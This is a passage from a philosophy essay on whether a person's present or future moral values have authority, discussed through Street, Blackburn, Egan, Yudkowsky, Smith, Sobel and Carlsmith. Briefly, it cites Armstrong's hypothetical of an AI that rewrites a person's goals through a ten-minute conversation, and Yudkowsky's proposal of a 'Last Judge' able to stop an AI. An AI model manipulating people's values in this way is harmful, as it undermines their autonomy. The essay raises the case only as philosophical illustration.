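Street's definition doesn't specify when the standpoint must be Anna's, and this matters a great deal. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), in a sentence Greif quotes, Street considers someone who had entered the world with radically different values, and writes that this person's reasons "would have been, or would become, radically different". The words "would become" suggest that a person's reasons can change during her life as her values do. Greif reads the theory this way too. Two words are weak evidence, and someone could construct a rival theory on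 which Anna's standpoint today settles what she has reason to do for the rest of her life. But a defender of that theory would need to explain why today's standpoint should settle this, and nothing about judging as such seems to single out one date.

On the likelier reading, Anna's present values have authority over what she has reason to do today, and her later values will have authority over what she has reason to do then. Greif thinks this makes constructivists "shortsighted", an objection he develops from one by Gary Jaeger. He imagines a man who deeply regrets having belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. If the man had been misinformed, or had suppressed a strong commitment to equality, he had a reason not to join even then. But if he knew all the relevant facts and was a racist at heart, nothing in his old standpoint counted decisively against joining. On this view, he therefore had no conclusive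 reason not to join, and his regret is a mistake. Street could perhaps reply that regret really expresses one's present values, but Greif asks why it then seems to be about the past.

Greif applies the same reasoning to the future and concludes that a person cannot correctly judge a radically different future self, or whether she wants to become that self. The second conclusion goes too far. Anna's present standpoint can settle whether she should try to avoid becoming someone who approves of cruelty, because that question is about her reasons today. She cares about the weak, who would suffer in ten years' time whether or not she still cared. But she cannot say that the later Anna will be overlooking a reason. So Street can support Anna's decision to resist, but not her belief that the later Anna has got something badly wrong.

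The drug in variant (c) illustrates this. Nothing in Anna's present standpoint supports taking it or believing what it would make her believe. But once it has removed her concern for the weak, her new standpoint may contain nothing that counts against cruelty, and "cruelty is permissible" may be true for her. Careless reasoning could have the same result. Greif points out that if a person mistakenly gives up a correct judgement, her remaining judgements give her a different set of reasons. If Anna misread an argument and stopped caring about the helpless, her later view could be correct by her new standpoint even though it was wrong by her old one.

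The outcome in variant (b) depends on which judgements Anna already holds. If they include all the argument's premises, she must give up either one of those premises or her view of cruelty. Street holds that scrutiny should begin with a person's most strongly held judgements, because they are more truly hers. On this view, Anna would keep her view of cruelty if she held it more strongly than the premises.

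Greif doubts that Street is entitled to this rule. Someone who reasons from a weaker value may be reasoning badly, but he is still valuing something, so the rule doesn't come from the nature of valuing. It is also unclear how to apply the rule when a strong value conflicts with several weaker ones. Greif's example is a closeted lesbian whose sexuality conflicts with her religion, her moral views and her fear of rejection. Anna has a similar problem if the argument has ten premises and she holds each a little less firmly than her view of cruelty. A definition of valuing seems unlikely to settle whether ten such judgements together outweigh one.

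### Improvement by one's own lights

Blackburn appeals to Anna's present values when she wonders whether she might be mistaken. As a quasi-realist, he does not make moral truth relative to a standpoint.

Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, quotes Blackburn's account in *Ruling Passions* (1998) of how people can worry that their own moral views are mistaken. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities to some degree, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, Anna worries that she is mistaken when she worries that she would abandon her view if she improved in the ways she admires. If she thinks boarding school harmless only because she has never imagined being eight and homesick, she is already making a mistake she could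 come to recognise.

The qualities on Blackburn's list can conflict, and Ridge complains that Blackburn gives no guidance about what counts as an improvement when they do. Anna would face this problem in variant (b). Accepting the argument might make her views more coherent, but she might also think that someone who has reasoned herself out of minding cruelty has lost some sensitivity. Ridge suggests appealing to a person's standards for her own judgements, which can include a view about which qualities matter more. That helps only if Anna has such a view, and she may never have needed one.

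### Egan's objection

Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that the account fails for a person's most basic moral beliefs. Applied to Anna, the argument goes like this:

1. For Anna to think that she might be mistaken is for her to think that some improvement might lead her to give up her belief.
2. A belief is *stable* if no change that she would endorse as an improvement would lead her to give it up.
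3. If Anna is sure that her belief about cruelty is stable, she therefore cannot coherently think that it might be mistaken.
4. She can think this about other people's stable beliefs. A consistent sadist might never give up his approval of cruelty through any change *he* would endorse, and Anna can still call him wrong, because she doesn't share his starting point.
5. So Anna has a guarantee against fundamental error that other people lack.

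The guarantee looks smug, and it is also hard to make sense of. Ridge notes that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can infer that they have the same guarantee. Anna today and Anna in ten years could be two of these people. If her belief that cruelty is wrong is stable today, and her belief that it is permissible is stable in ten years, she will be unable to suppose herself mistaken at either time, yet she can't be right both times.

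Whether her present belief *is* stable depends on who judges the improvements. Egan speaks in one place of a single change and in another of a course of changes, and Ridge distinguishes three ways of understanding the latter. They give different results for Anna:

| Kind of stability | Who must regard the changes as improvements | Would the argument in (b) show that her belief is unstable? | Would the drug in (c)? |
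|---|---|---|---|
| From-now | Anna today, judging the whole series | Yes, if she already welcomes arguments of that kind | No |
| Each-stage | Anna at each step, judging that step | Yes, if she finds it sound when she hears it | Only if she would endorse each dose as it came |
| Endgame | The later Anna, looking back | Yes | Yes, if she still thinks the change did her good |

Ridge prefers the each-stage reading, because a person whose belief is stable in that sense has no rational way to abandon it. But if it is used to test whether Anna's reflection has gone well, a long series of small changes can pass even though the first self would have been appalled by the last, as in Armstrong's chain of selves. The from-now reading prevents this by making today's Anna the final judge of what counts as an improvement. This gives a lot of authority to someone who suspects that she is wrong about many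 moral questions, perhaps including what makes a moral judgement good.

In a 2009 reply to Egan, Blackburn pointed out that "improving change" can mean a change that really is an improvement or one that the believer would regard as such. Egan defines stability using the second sense, but his conclusion requires the first. Anna's belief might survive every change she would regard as an improvement only because she is too complacent to recognise an improvement that would change her mind. She can therefore think that a stable belief of hers might be wrong.

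Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, objects to this reply. His example is Ava, who believes that it is wrong to eat meat. She might reasonably think that her belief could be mistaken even if it survived full information, careful reflection and everything else that makes a judge ideal. Blackburn answers that if the belief is false, she could still improve by replacing it with the truth. Beddor argues that this makes the account circular, because Blackburn set out to explain the thought of moral error in terms of improvement and now explains improvement partly in terms of avoiding moral error.

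Ridge is more sympathetic. He agrees that Egan ran the two meanings together, but complains that Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind a person expresses when she says she might be fundamentally mistaken. He reports that Sebastian Köhler also argued in 2015 that the challenge survives Blackburn's reply. Ridge's complaint seems fair. A realist can say that Ava is unsure whether she has the facts right, but quasi-realists have promised to earn the right to talk this way.

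Beddor therefore drops the appeal to improvement. He suggests that someone who says "It might be raining" expresses some confidence that it is raining and does not describe her evidence. Likewise, when Ava says she might be mistaken about meat, she expresses some confidence that eating it is not wrong. She can keep some of that confidence even supposing that her belief would survive every improvement, so her doubt is coherent.

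If moral judgements are attitudes more like desires than like beliefs, it is hard to explain moral confidence. It can't just be strength of disapproval, because, as Michael Smith pointed out in 2002, a person can be fairly confident that something is terribly wrong, or almost certain that it is slightly wrong. Beddor follows a suggestion by Andrew Sepielli and uses two attitudes to explain this. If Ava thinks eating meat is wrong, how wrong she thinks it is depends on how severely she would have people blamed for it. How confident she is depends on how strongly she favours blaming them in that way or, in the version Beddor prefers, on how far she plans to do so.

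It is not obvious that such plans come in exact degrees or obey the laws of probability, and Beddor accepts that an expressivist has to show that they do. Ridge's solution also relies on moral confidence, and he describes his aim as reducing two problems to one. If someone can solve the remaining problem, Anna can say that even her most stable belief might be wrong, and she can use Bayes's theorem to weigh Omega's forecast much as a realist would.

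Others have tried to show that expressivists can accept Egan's conclusion. Bex-Priestley (2018) grants that expressivists cannot coherently think themselves fundamentally mistaken, but denies that this is bad. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) asks what is wrong with being smug and argues that answering this question makes the objection less worrying. Anna can listen to people and admit her ordinary errors without supposing that her deepest values might be wrong. But she takes Omega's forecast seriously partly because she thinks they might be, so Beddor's approach fits her better.

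A quasi-realist can still condemn what happens in variant (c). Anna does not admire the drug as a way of forming opinions, so she can say that it would make her worse and that her later view would be false. She doesn't need to add "relative to me now", as Street apparently would. The later Anna can call the present one mistaken in the same unqualified way, and Blackburn gives neither a neutral position from which to decide between their views.

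### A fixed meaning for "right"

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky tries to explain why wanting to kill people wouldn't make it right to kill them, even though no moral facts exist apart from minds. He compares two ways of using the word "sexy". One can treat it as having two inputs, an admirer and an object of admiration, so that the answer changes with the admirer. Or one can use it for one particular taste, in which case only the object varies. For "right", the two possibilities are

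Right(person, act) and Right₀(act),

where the 0 marks a standard that the speaker's values have already fixed. Yudkowsky thinks that he uses the word in the second way. Right₀ is an enormous computation that asks whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else.

If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, the two-input function would use his altered values and might classify the killing as right. Right₀ would not, because the pill changes him but not the computation. He might kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

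To show how such a judgement could be true, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically perceives the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by five. A group of 17 would look "remainder-2-ish". The objects have no extra physical property of this kind, but it is still true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3. He thinks the judgement that an action is right can be true in the same way.

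His present moral judgements can be wrong because nobody can write out the whole computation, which also includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. His current values are therefore only an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing every argument, so far as it makes sense to speak of one. He also gives gut reactions no special protection. Someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts them, and calls this a moral intuition, still needs an argument. Others can reply that such a marriage harms nobody if both people consent.

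This seems to give Anna what she wanted in variant (c). The drug cannot make cruelty right, and she can say that the later Anna will act wrongly. But the later Anna will presumably use "right" for whatever computation she is then running. If so, she will say something true when she calls cruelty right, and she won't contradict the present Anna. Prinz's relativism had the same consequence, which fitted badly with the recoil. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about other minds. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it, the other two may have nothing left to say to him except that fairness means a third each, whatever he thinks. Yudkowsky does not expect any argument to persuade every possible mind. The altered Anna could be one of the minds that the present Anna's arguments fail to persuade, and then the fixed meaning of the present Anna's word would not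 bind her.

In variant (b), his account gives the later verdict surprising weight. If the arguments that would sway Anna are part of what she means by "right", and a good argument would sway her towards permitting cruelty, then what she meant by "right" may have permitted cruelty all along. Omega's forecast would then be close to a report of the correct answer, and she would be mistaken to recoil from it.

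Much depends on what counts as an argument, since clever rhetoric might also sway her. Yudkowsky says that the computation determines this too, so her own standards can exclude rhetoric. But she can't inspect the computation, so she might not be able to tell whether her standards would exclude a brilliant essay in favour of cruelty. He doesn't address here how to work out what a person would want after a million years of thought, which he discusses elsewhere as "coherent extrapolated volition".

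### Authority of verdicts and authority of standards

Anna's present values include *verdicts*, such as "Cruelty is wrong", and *standards of revision*, which are views about how to change one's mind, such as "I should hear from the people affected before I decide what they are owed". Someone who says that her present values have authority could mean either kind. The difference matters because following her standards faithfully might lead her to reject her verdicts.

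In Street's theory, verdicts and standards both belong to a person's standpoint, and each counts for as much as she cares about it. Anna's verdict on cruelty therefore has some authority of its own, and can override a standard that she holds less strongly. The only rules she cannot revise are those that anyone must follow to count as judging at all, and these don't rule out cruelty. Greif borrows Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to inflict as much pain as he can and makes no factual mistakes. On Street's view, this Caligula has most reason to torture people. Anna's verdict is safer than the example might suggest, because much else that she values presumably supports it, but the theory itself does not provide that support.

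Blackburn's admired qualities are mostly standards for revising verdicts, and a verdict has to give way if improvement in those qualities would overturn it. But verdicts are hard to keep out of the standards entirely. Anna would hardly call someone sensitive if they watched helpless creatures suffer and saw no reason to stop it. Her condemnation of cruelty may therefore be part of her idea of a good moral judge, unlike her opinions about gossip. But if she decided that nobody who approved of cruelty could count as sensitive, her test would be as circular as defining a sound process by its result.

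Yudkowsky treats both verdicts and standards as open to revision. He thinks that for any part of morality, one can imagine another part that overrides it. For example, it would be wrong to pull a child off the railway tracks if doing so left everyone on Earth unable to love. He recommends examining each part of one's morality using all the other parts one still trusts. Anna can therefore test a standard against a verdict as well as a verdict against a standard. Suppose she has always accepted the conclusion of any valid argument whose premises each seem likely. If such an argument leads to cruelty, she may decide that the standard was too lax. She would have a good reason besides disliking the conclusion, because ten premises that are each likely can easily include a false one.

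The eighteenth-century man who recoils from rights for women shows why she needs that further reason. Suppose he already believes that he should hear from people before deciding what they are owed. If he listens to women and finds that he has no answer to them, his verdict will have failed by his own standard. He could keep the verdict by dropping the standard, but he would be dropping it only because of the conclusion it was leading him towards. If present verdicts had authority whether or not they met a person's own standards, he would be entitled to stop listening.

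So the case for present authority is stronger for standards than for verdicts. Anna already suspects that some of her verdicts are wrong, and she relies on her standards to find out which. Her standards give her good grounds to refuse the drug in variant (c), even if it would make her kinder to the weak, unless she thinks the kindness matters more than how she came by it. In variant (b), the same standards require her to hear the argument and perhaps to accept it. But if she is tired or flattered when she applies them, she may reach a conclusion they do not support.

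## The idealised self as the standard

Anna may apply her own standards badly because she is tired, flattered or ignorant of something. One remedy is to ask what she would conclude if she were none of these. Many philosophers go further and think that what an improved version of a person would want determines what is good for her. On this view, authority belongs to an idealised Anna who may never exist. The later Anna in Omega's forecast has authority only to the extent that she resembles this ideal, and ten years of reading and arguing may not bring a person very close to it.

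### Advice from a better-informed self

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still be better off eating some. In both cases, what the person would want if she knew what the options were like seems to count for more than what she wants now.

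Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this view in 1986. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* states it as the claim that something is good for a person if her fully rational and fully informed self would want her actual self to desire it. Railton has the ideal self want things *for the actual self* because the two are in different positions. For example, a fully informed Anna would have no use for a dictionary, but she would want the actual Anna to own one.

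The ideal self is an *adviser* who takes the actual person's limitations into account, not an *exemplar* for her to copy. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, illustrates the difference with a man who cares only about pleasure and pain. He would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate, but he can resist the chocolate only by doing something painful to himself. An exemplar would eat the apple, but an adviser would consider the pain and might tell him to have the chocolate.

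Omega told Anna what she would come to think, but not what her later self would advise her to do. The later Anna might believe that cruelty is permissible and still want the present Anna to avoid it, because being cruel would make her present self miserable with guilt.

An adviser's full information can also make her a poor standard for someone who lacks it. Frank Jackson, writing in the same journal issue as Smith, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs. One of A and C would cure her patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Drug B would very probably give a partial cure. A is in fact the cure, so her fully informed self would want her to give A. Jackson thinks she ought to give B, because it is wrong to gamble with the patient's life, though he acknowledges that others disagree. If he is right, the risk of wronging the weak gives Anna a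 reason to avoid cruelty even if her ideal self knows that cruelty is permissible.

### Whether ideal selves would agree

Railton's formula concerns what is good for a person, whereas Anna wants to know whether cruelty is wrong. Michael Smith used a similar idea to answer moral questions in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that something is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism, that is, once they knew all the relevant facts and their desires formed a coherent and unified set.

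By itself, this allows different people's ideal selves to want different things, and morality would then vary from person to person. Smith thought morality was more objective than that, so he added that all *possible* ideal reasoners would converge on the same basic desires. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and creatures who wanted something else would have a different morality.

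He expected convergence because moral arguments should improve as people get better at critical thinking, and because people's desires tend to change with their beliefs about what is desirable. If he had been right, Anna's ideal self would agree with every other ideal reasoner.

Smith now thinks this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their beliefs coherent and find reasons to reject the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. To show that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to show that this philosopher began from bad premises. The obvious test is whether the premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But what is desirable was supposed to depend on what ideal reasoners agree about, so Smith can't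 use it to decide who the ideal reasoners are.

Smith therefore defends a more limited convergence, on different grounds. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, is one that lives successfully off its host. Smith thinks *agent* is also such a kind, and that an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, and would still do so if her circumstances were different. The main threats to her reliability are her own later desires, which may conflict with her present ones, and other agents, who may get in her way. Both threats shrink if every agent wants all agents to have the abilities they need and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith concludes that all possible ideal agents have these two desires, whatever else they want.

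This would count against the later Anna, since cruelty usually interferes with its victims, and Smith counts infants and many animals as agents. It would also count against burning her books, because an ideal agent does not obstruct her later self's learning. She may, however, obstruct later desires that she could satisfy only by interfering with someone else.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism. This does not obviously follow, even if agents in general would be more reliable with them. Smith could tell a tyrant that his success is fragile, because he could easily have been weaker than his victims, but the tyrant might agree and decide to take the risk. Smith also postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one, and he admits that it leaves the content and relative weight of the two desires vague.

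Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the same idea to artificial intelligence. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Armstrong imagined his chain of selves as an argument against this proposal. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to be cautious about wishes that would be very hard to explain to people as they are now. He suggests that selves this remote should be able to forbid things more easily than demand them. If they valued cheesecake for incomprehensible reasons, that might be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but hardly a reason to fill people's lives with them. He also recognises that people may recoil from where their own values lead. He says interracial marriage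 would have disgusted most American abolitionists of 1800, who might have questioned abolition if they had seen that it led there. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to inspect the outcome and stop the AI if necessary, but worries that this could give the past a veto over the future.

### Too many voices

Sobel defends full-information accounts, but in 1994 he raised a serious difficulty for them. The adviser is supposed to know what each life open to a person would be like, but some experiences make others impossible. In his example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

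The adviser's opinions may therefore depend on the order in which she has tried things. An Anna who worked in a hospital before joining the army might think differently about cruelty from one who did the reverse. Many informed Annas then each have some claim to advise the actual Anna, which is why people call the problem "too many voices".

One could try wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all her memories at the end. She would then have experienced each life without interference from the others, but she would still have to compare them, and how she did so might depend on her character by then. A simpler reply is to accept that there are many informed Annas and follow them where they agree. They might disagree about ambition or solitude but all condemn cruelty. Some questions about Anna's good would then have no answer, which seems tolerable, since it is not obvious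 that every choice between two lives has a right answer.

### An adviser who leaves her cold

Even if the voices agreed, Anna might not care what they said. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information could change someone so much that her reactions would lose their authority for the person she used to be. This is a problem for Railton in particular, because he wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating".

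Sobel replies that people need not feel alienated from something just because they don't want it yet. If Anna has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it, it suits her. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd for them not to ask for fear that the answer would give them alien desires. For Sobel, it is enough that accurate information would engage the desires and feelings the person actually has.

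Anna's recoil tests this reply because she is appalled by the later verdict, not merely indifferent to it. Her first reaction proves little, because Omega has shown her only the conclusion. In variant (a), she would stop recoiling as soon as she learned that the creatures feel nothing, and the verdict would pass. In variant (b), she would have to hear the argument first. If she understood it fully and was still appalled, Sobel could no longer attribute her reaction to a lack of information. He would have to find some other fault in it, or admit that this adviser had become alien to her.

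The information has to remove the recoil by engaging concerns that Anna already has. Removing the recoil isn't enough by itself, because the drug in variant (c) would do that too. In variant (d), nobody can carry out the test, since Anna could not understand the information.

The test works better for questions about Anna's own good than for moral questions. A landlord who feels nothing when he learns that he ought to repair his tenants' heating still ought to repair it. And if cruelty is permissible, Anna would have to stop thinking it wrong, but she wouldn't have to find it attractive.

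### Why improve the judge?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should idealise at all. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch charged, because there is a correct time independent of the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were simply whatever her watch showed, the watch could never be wrong and she would not have that reason. Idealisers think that the ideal self's attitudes make things valuable, so they seem to have no similar reason to idealise.

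Enoch considers other reasons for idealising. One is that it gives more plausible results than the view that whatever people actually want is good for them, but he thinks it is ad hoc to adjust a theory merely to get the right results. Another is that people try to imagine their options more vividly before they choose. He thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth about value to discover. He allows that an idealiser who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a better position.

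Sobel answers that the independent truth to be discovered is about what the options are like, not how valuable they are. A researcher who wants to know which flavour of ice cream someone likes best will have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she can't still taste toothpaste. He wants her to respond to the ice cream as it is, and he doesn't assume that there is a flavour she ought to prefer. Similarly, a desire that depends on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing. The woman who longs for her sweetheart wants a happy marriage that is not available.

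Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how many roles it can play. He agrees that subjectivists have to idealise, but not that they have to do it the way most of them do.

Sobel's answer seems right, but it justifies only fairly modest improvements. It would give Anna accurate beliefs about what the weak can feel and a vivid sense of what cruelty does to them. It does not explain why her ideal self should also be more empathetic, have simpler principles, or have resolved her conflicting intuitions in a particular way. People could agree completely about what cruelty is like and still differ in all these respects.

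### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith had taken idealising subjectivism as roughly his best guess about metaethics when he published *On the limits of idealized values* in 2021. He doubts the view partly because a fully informed person would be so strange. No human brain could hold all the facts, so he imagines galaxy Joe, an enhanced version of himself with an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy.

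Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. Immensely complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny machines like mirrors, computing something that humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

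Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe's preference if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether that process revealed something precious or turned galaxy Joe into something alien. A realist would say that one of the two worlds is better, even if nobody can find out which. An idealiser has to decide whether galaxy Joe is the right ideal self before galaxy Joe's preference can make either world better.

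This would be easier if human values were like those of Clippy, an imaginary robot with the goal "maximise paperclips" written into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy more intelligent, leave the slot alone, and know that its values had not changed. But they wouldn't need an ideal Clippy to find out what it valued, because they could read the slot. Humans have no such slot, only a jumble of feelings, habits and principles from which idealisation is supposed to produce a definite set of values. An idealiser can't simply require the procedure to preserve a person's values, because on this view the procedure determines what those values are.

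### Three ways to choose the procedure

Some idealising procedures are plainly unsuitable. If we rewired a person's brain until she wanted only to eat bricks, nobody would think this revealed the value of eating bricks. It is harder to say what makes other procedures better. *On the limits of idealized values* considers three ways of choosing a procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised attitudes.

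Full information is the most promising standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes. A fully informed person knows everything she could learn about the world, and how she responds to it is up to her. Carlsmith finds this appealing but doubts that it is enough. Some people would rather keep their illusions, and it is unclear why their ideal selves should have to lose them. It also doesn't seem right to give a fully informed being authority over the creature it came from just because of what it knows. Someone deciding whether to have an old dog put down would hardly ask what the dog would want if it were intelligent enough to be fully informed.

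Idealisers face a deeper problem if, like Carlsmith, they think that facts can't settle what a person should want for its own sake, because then even all the facts together can't settle it. Someone torn between compassion and loyalty could remain torn after learning every fact. Her ideal self would need further rules, such as how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, or how to combine her conflicting values into one decision, and the facts don't determine those rules either. Preferring simple theories is justified in science because they often turn out to be true, but it can't have the same justification in ethics if there is no independent truth about value.

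The rules could instead be the ones the person actually favours. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, so her ideal self would not have this desire. However, people can be as confused about these rules as about anything else. The rules someone chose for settling his inner conflicts might depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast.

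It is also unclear why Harriet's wish about her desire should outrank the desire itself, since both are things she wants. This challenges the priority that Anna's standards of revision seemed to have over her verdicts. Using her standards to find mistakes in her verdicts does not make the standards infallible. They would be infallible if whatever procedure she now favoured were automatically the right one, but some people favour procedures that would fix their beliefs before they had learned much. Carlsmith thinks that someone may reasonably question her favourite procedure if she finds that it would make her lose a value she cherishes. Anna would be doing this if Omega's forecast made her doubt her plan to reflect.

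People who favour bad procedures might choose better ones if they were idealised, but idealisers would then need to say how to idealise them, which was the original problem. It is like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. The approval of people who have been through a procedure is not enough either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well be grateful for the brainwashing.

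Carlsmith also considers having each step of the idealisation checked. He could say that what is valuable relative to him is what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after considering it for a thousand years. But he sees no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years, or to leave the second ten unchecked. If every copy needs a supervisor, none can begin, and he imagines an army of ghostly Joes waiting for their supervisors to arrive.

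A commenter on the essay suggested taking "baby steps", with the self at each step approving the next step. A slightly improved self could probably judge better than the present one how to improve further. The commenter offered this as a heuristic, not a definition of goodness, and expected it to become less useful once people had dealt with their most obvious and urgent problems. That restriction is sensible, because each self in Armstrong's chain also approves of the next.

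### Convergence and tolerance

The difficulties Carlsmith raises matter less if all reasonable procedures for idealising a person give the same result. He allows that they might, but he doesn't rely on it. Idealisers could also tolerate a good deal of disagreement among a person's possible ideal selves. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, and similarly, there may be things that nearly all of those selves reject. None of Carlsmith's remotely plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to torture them.

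Anna might have said the same about herself before she met Omega. She now knows of at least one route on which years of apparent reflection lead her to permit cruelty. She could ask Omega about a thousand other routes, on which she read different books or met different people, excluding any that involved something like a drug. If she came to permit cruelty on only a dozen, she could reasonably regard these as aberrations. If she did so on about half, a tolerant idealiser would have to say that it is indeterminate, relative to her, whether cruelty is permissible. If she did so on 990, almost all her ideal selves would agree that cruelty is permissible, but she might recoil from every one of those selves.

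### A self who might be Voldemort

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self could turn out to be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend wrongly assumed that he would have to accept Voldemort's values. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," Carlsmith writes. The friend could reject those values, even if every procedure he considered ideal produced them. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is just another fact, and he has to choose how to respond to it.

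He thinks that many idealisers are too *passive*, a term he takes from Ruth Chang. They treat the ideal self's values much as realists treat moral facts, as something to discover and obey. He illustrates the problem with the view that a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. When a fully informed person asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. But she would try to do what she should, so she has to ask again what that is, and she can escape this circle only by making a choice.

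On Carlsmith's view, people must therefore create some of their values by choosing, which brings him closer to existentialism than to realism. He still finds ideal selves useful. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. But he regards it as an adviser he may choose to trust, and he trusts it less the stranger it becomes.

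This means Anna would not have to adopt the later Anna's values just because the later Anna was her ideal self. But it doesn't follow that her present judgement has authority instead. That she condemns cruelty today is also just a fact about her. Carlsmith tells his friend that he may reject even strong parts of himself, and the later Anna would be equally free to reject that condemnation.

Carlsmith says that choices like Anna's are in a sense infallible, because they create a standard rather than try to meet one. He thinks they differ from picking at random between two identical things, since the person isn't indifferent, but he admits that he has no worked-out account of them. If such a choice needs no basis in anything the person already values, then the friend could choose to be Voldemort just as infallibly as he could refuse, and Carlsmith has removed authority altogether.

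The friend's distress suggests a better interpretation. He was upset because he already cared about the people someone like Voldemort would hurt, so he would not be choosing from nothing. Anna likewise cares about the weak and can reject the later view for their sake. If she draws on what she already values, her present values have authority over what she does today, much as they do in Street's theory. She would create something only where those values conflict or give no answer, and she would have to decide which mattered more.

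However, Anna's refusal would not bind her later self. If she still became the woman Omega showed her, the refusal would be one more fact for the later Anna to respond to.

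## Telling moral learning from mere alteration

Neither the present Anna nor the later one can claim authority over the other just by citing her own judgement. But few people treat all changes of mind alike. Anna would be glad to learn that the creatures she worried about feel nothing, whereas she would refuse the drug even if Omega told her she would be grateful for it afterwards. If she could say what distinguishes these changes, she could use that distinction to assess her own years of reflection. She would need to be able to apply it without first deciding whether cruelty is wrong.

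### Four criteria

One might say that a change of moral view counts as learning only if:

1. it rests on true information (*information*);
2. it would not have worked with any content whatever (*content*);
3. the earlier self endorses the method that produced it (*endorsement*);
4. the later self can explain what the earlier one got wrong (*explanation*).

The information criterion handles variant (a) easily, and it excludes views that rest on lies. But truths can mislead people too. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the chain of selves said that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about other people, and a hundred stories about people treating each other badly might make him care less, even though all the stories could be true. Some changes that look like learning also involve almost no new information. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who knows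 that $10,000 given to a malaria charity can be expected to save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. He has not taken in what he knows, and would want to donate if he imagined those lives more vividly.

The content criterion is meant for people like Bob, a fiery orator in the same essay. Suppose Bob could convince his listeners of anything. If he convinced Anna that cruelty is permissible, his success would have nothing to do with cruelty, since he could as easily have convinced her of the opposite. A realist can say that his success is therefore no evidence for what he says. Carlsmith points out that subjectivists can't give this reason, because on their view there is no independent truth for Bob's listeners to miss. He also notes that people become attached to their home towns and families more or less regardless of what these are like, and would have loved others if they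 had grown up elsewhere. That seems harmless, perhaps because people can love their home town without thinking it better than others. The criterion is more plausible for beliefs about how everyone should behave.

Whether the earlier self endorses a method depends on how one describes it. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with you. Most people would say no, but most would object to brainwashing people into perfect obedience. He then supposes that the other speaker is an AI that can rewrite a person's goals in those ten minutes, so that the conversation is the brainwashing. People approve of conversation because they assume it will have roughly its usual effects.

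So Anna has to decide how much the earlier self may know about the outcome. If the earlier self knows nothing about it, she will approve of the conversation. If she knows what the conclusion will be, she may refuse only because she dislikes it, whatever she thinks of the conversation itself.

The explanation criterion also fits Betty, another of Carlsmith's characters, who feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her passion came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers, she would reject it. The later Betty can tell the earlier one what went wrong, and the earlier one would recognize it as a fault. John Newton gave the same kind of explanation for his years as a slave-ship captain.

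But nearly everyone who has changed their mind can tell such a story. The later Anna might say that she used to condemn cruelty only because her mother was kind. This explains why she held the old view but gives no reason to think it false. The criterion is useful only if the earlier self could recognise the alleged fault before accepting the new view. The earlier Anna could recognise that she was trying to impress Beatrice, but she could agree that she "hadn't seen that the weak don't matter" only if she already accepted the new view.

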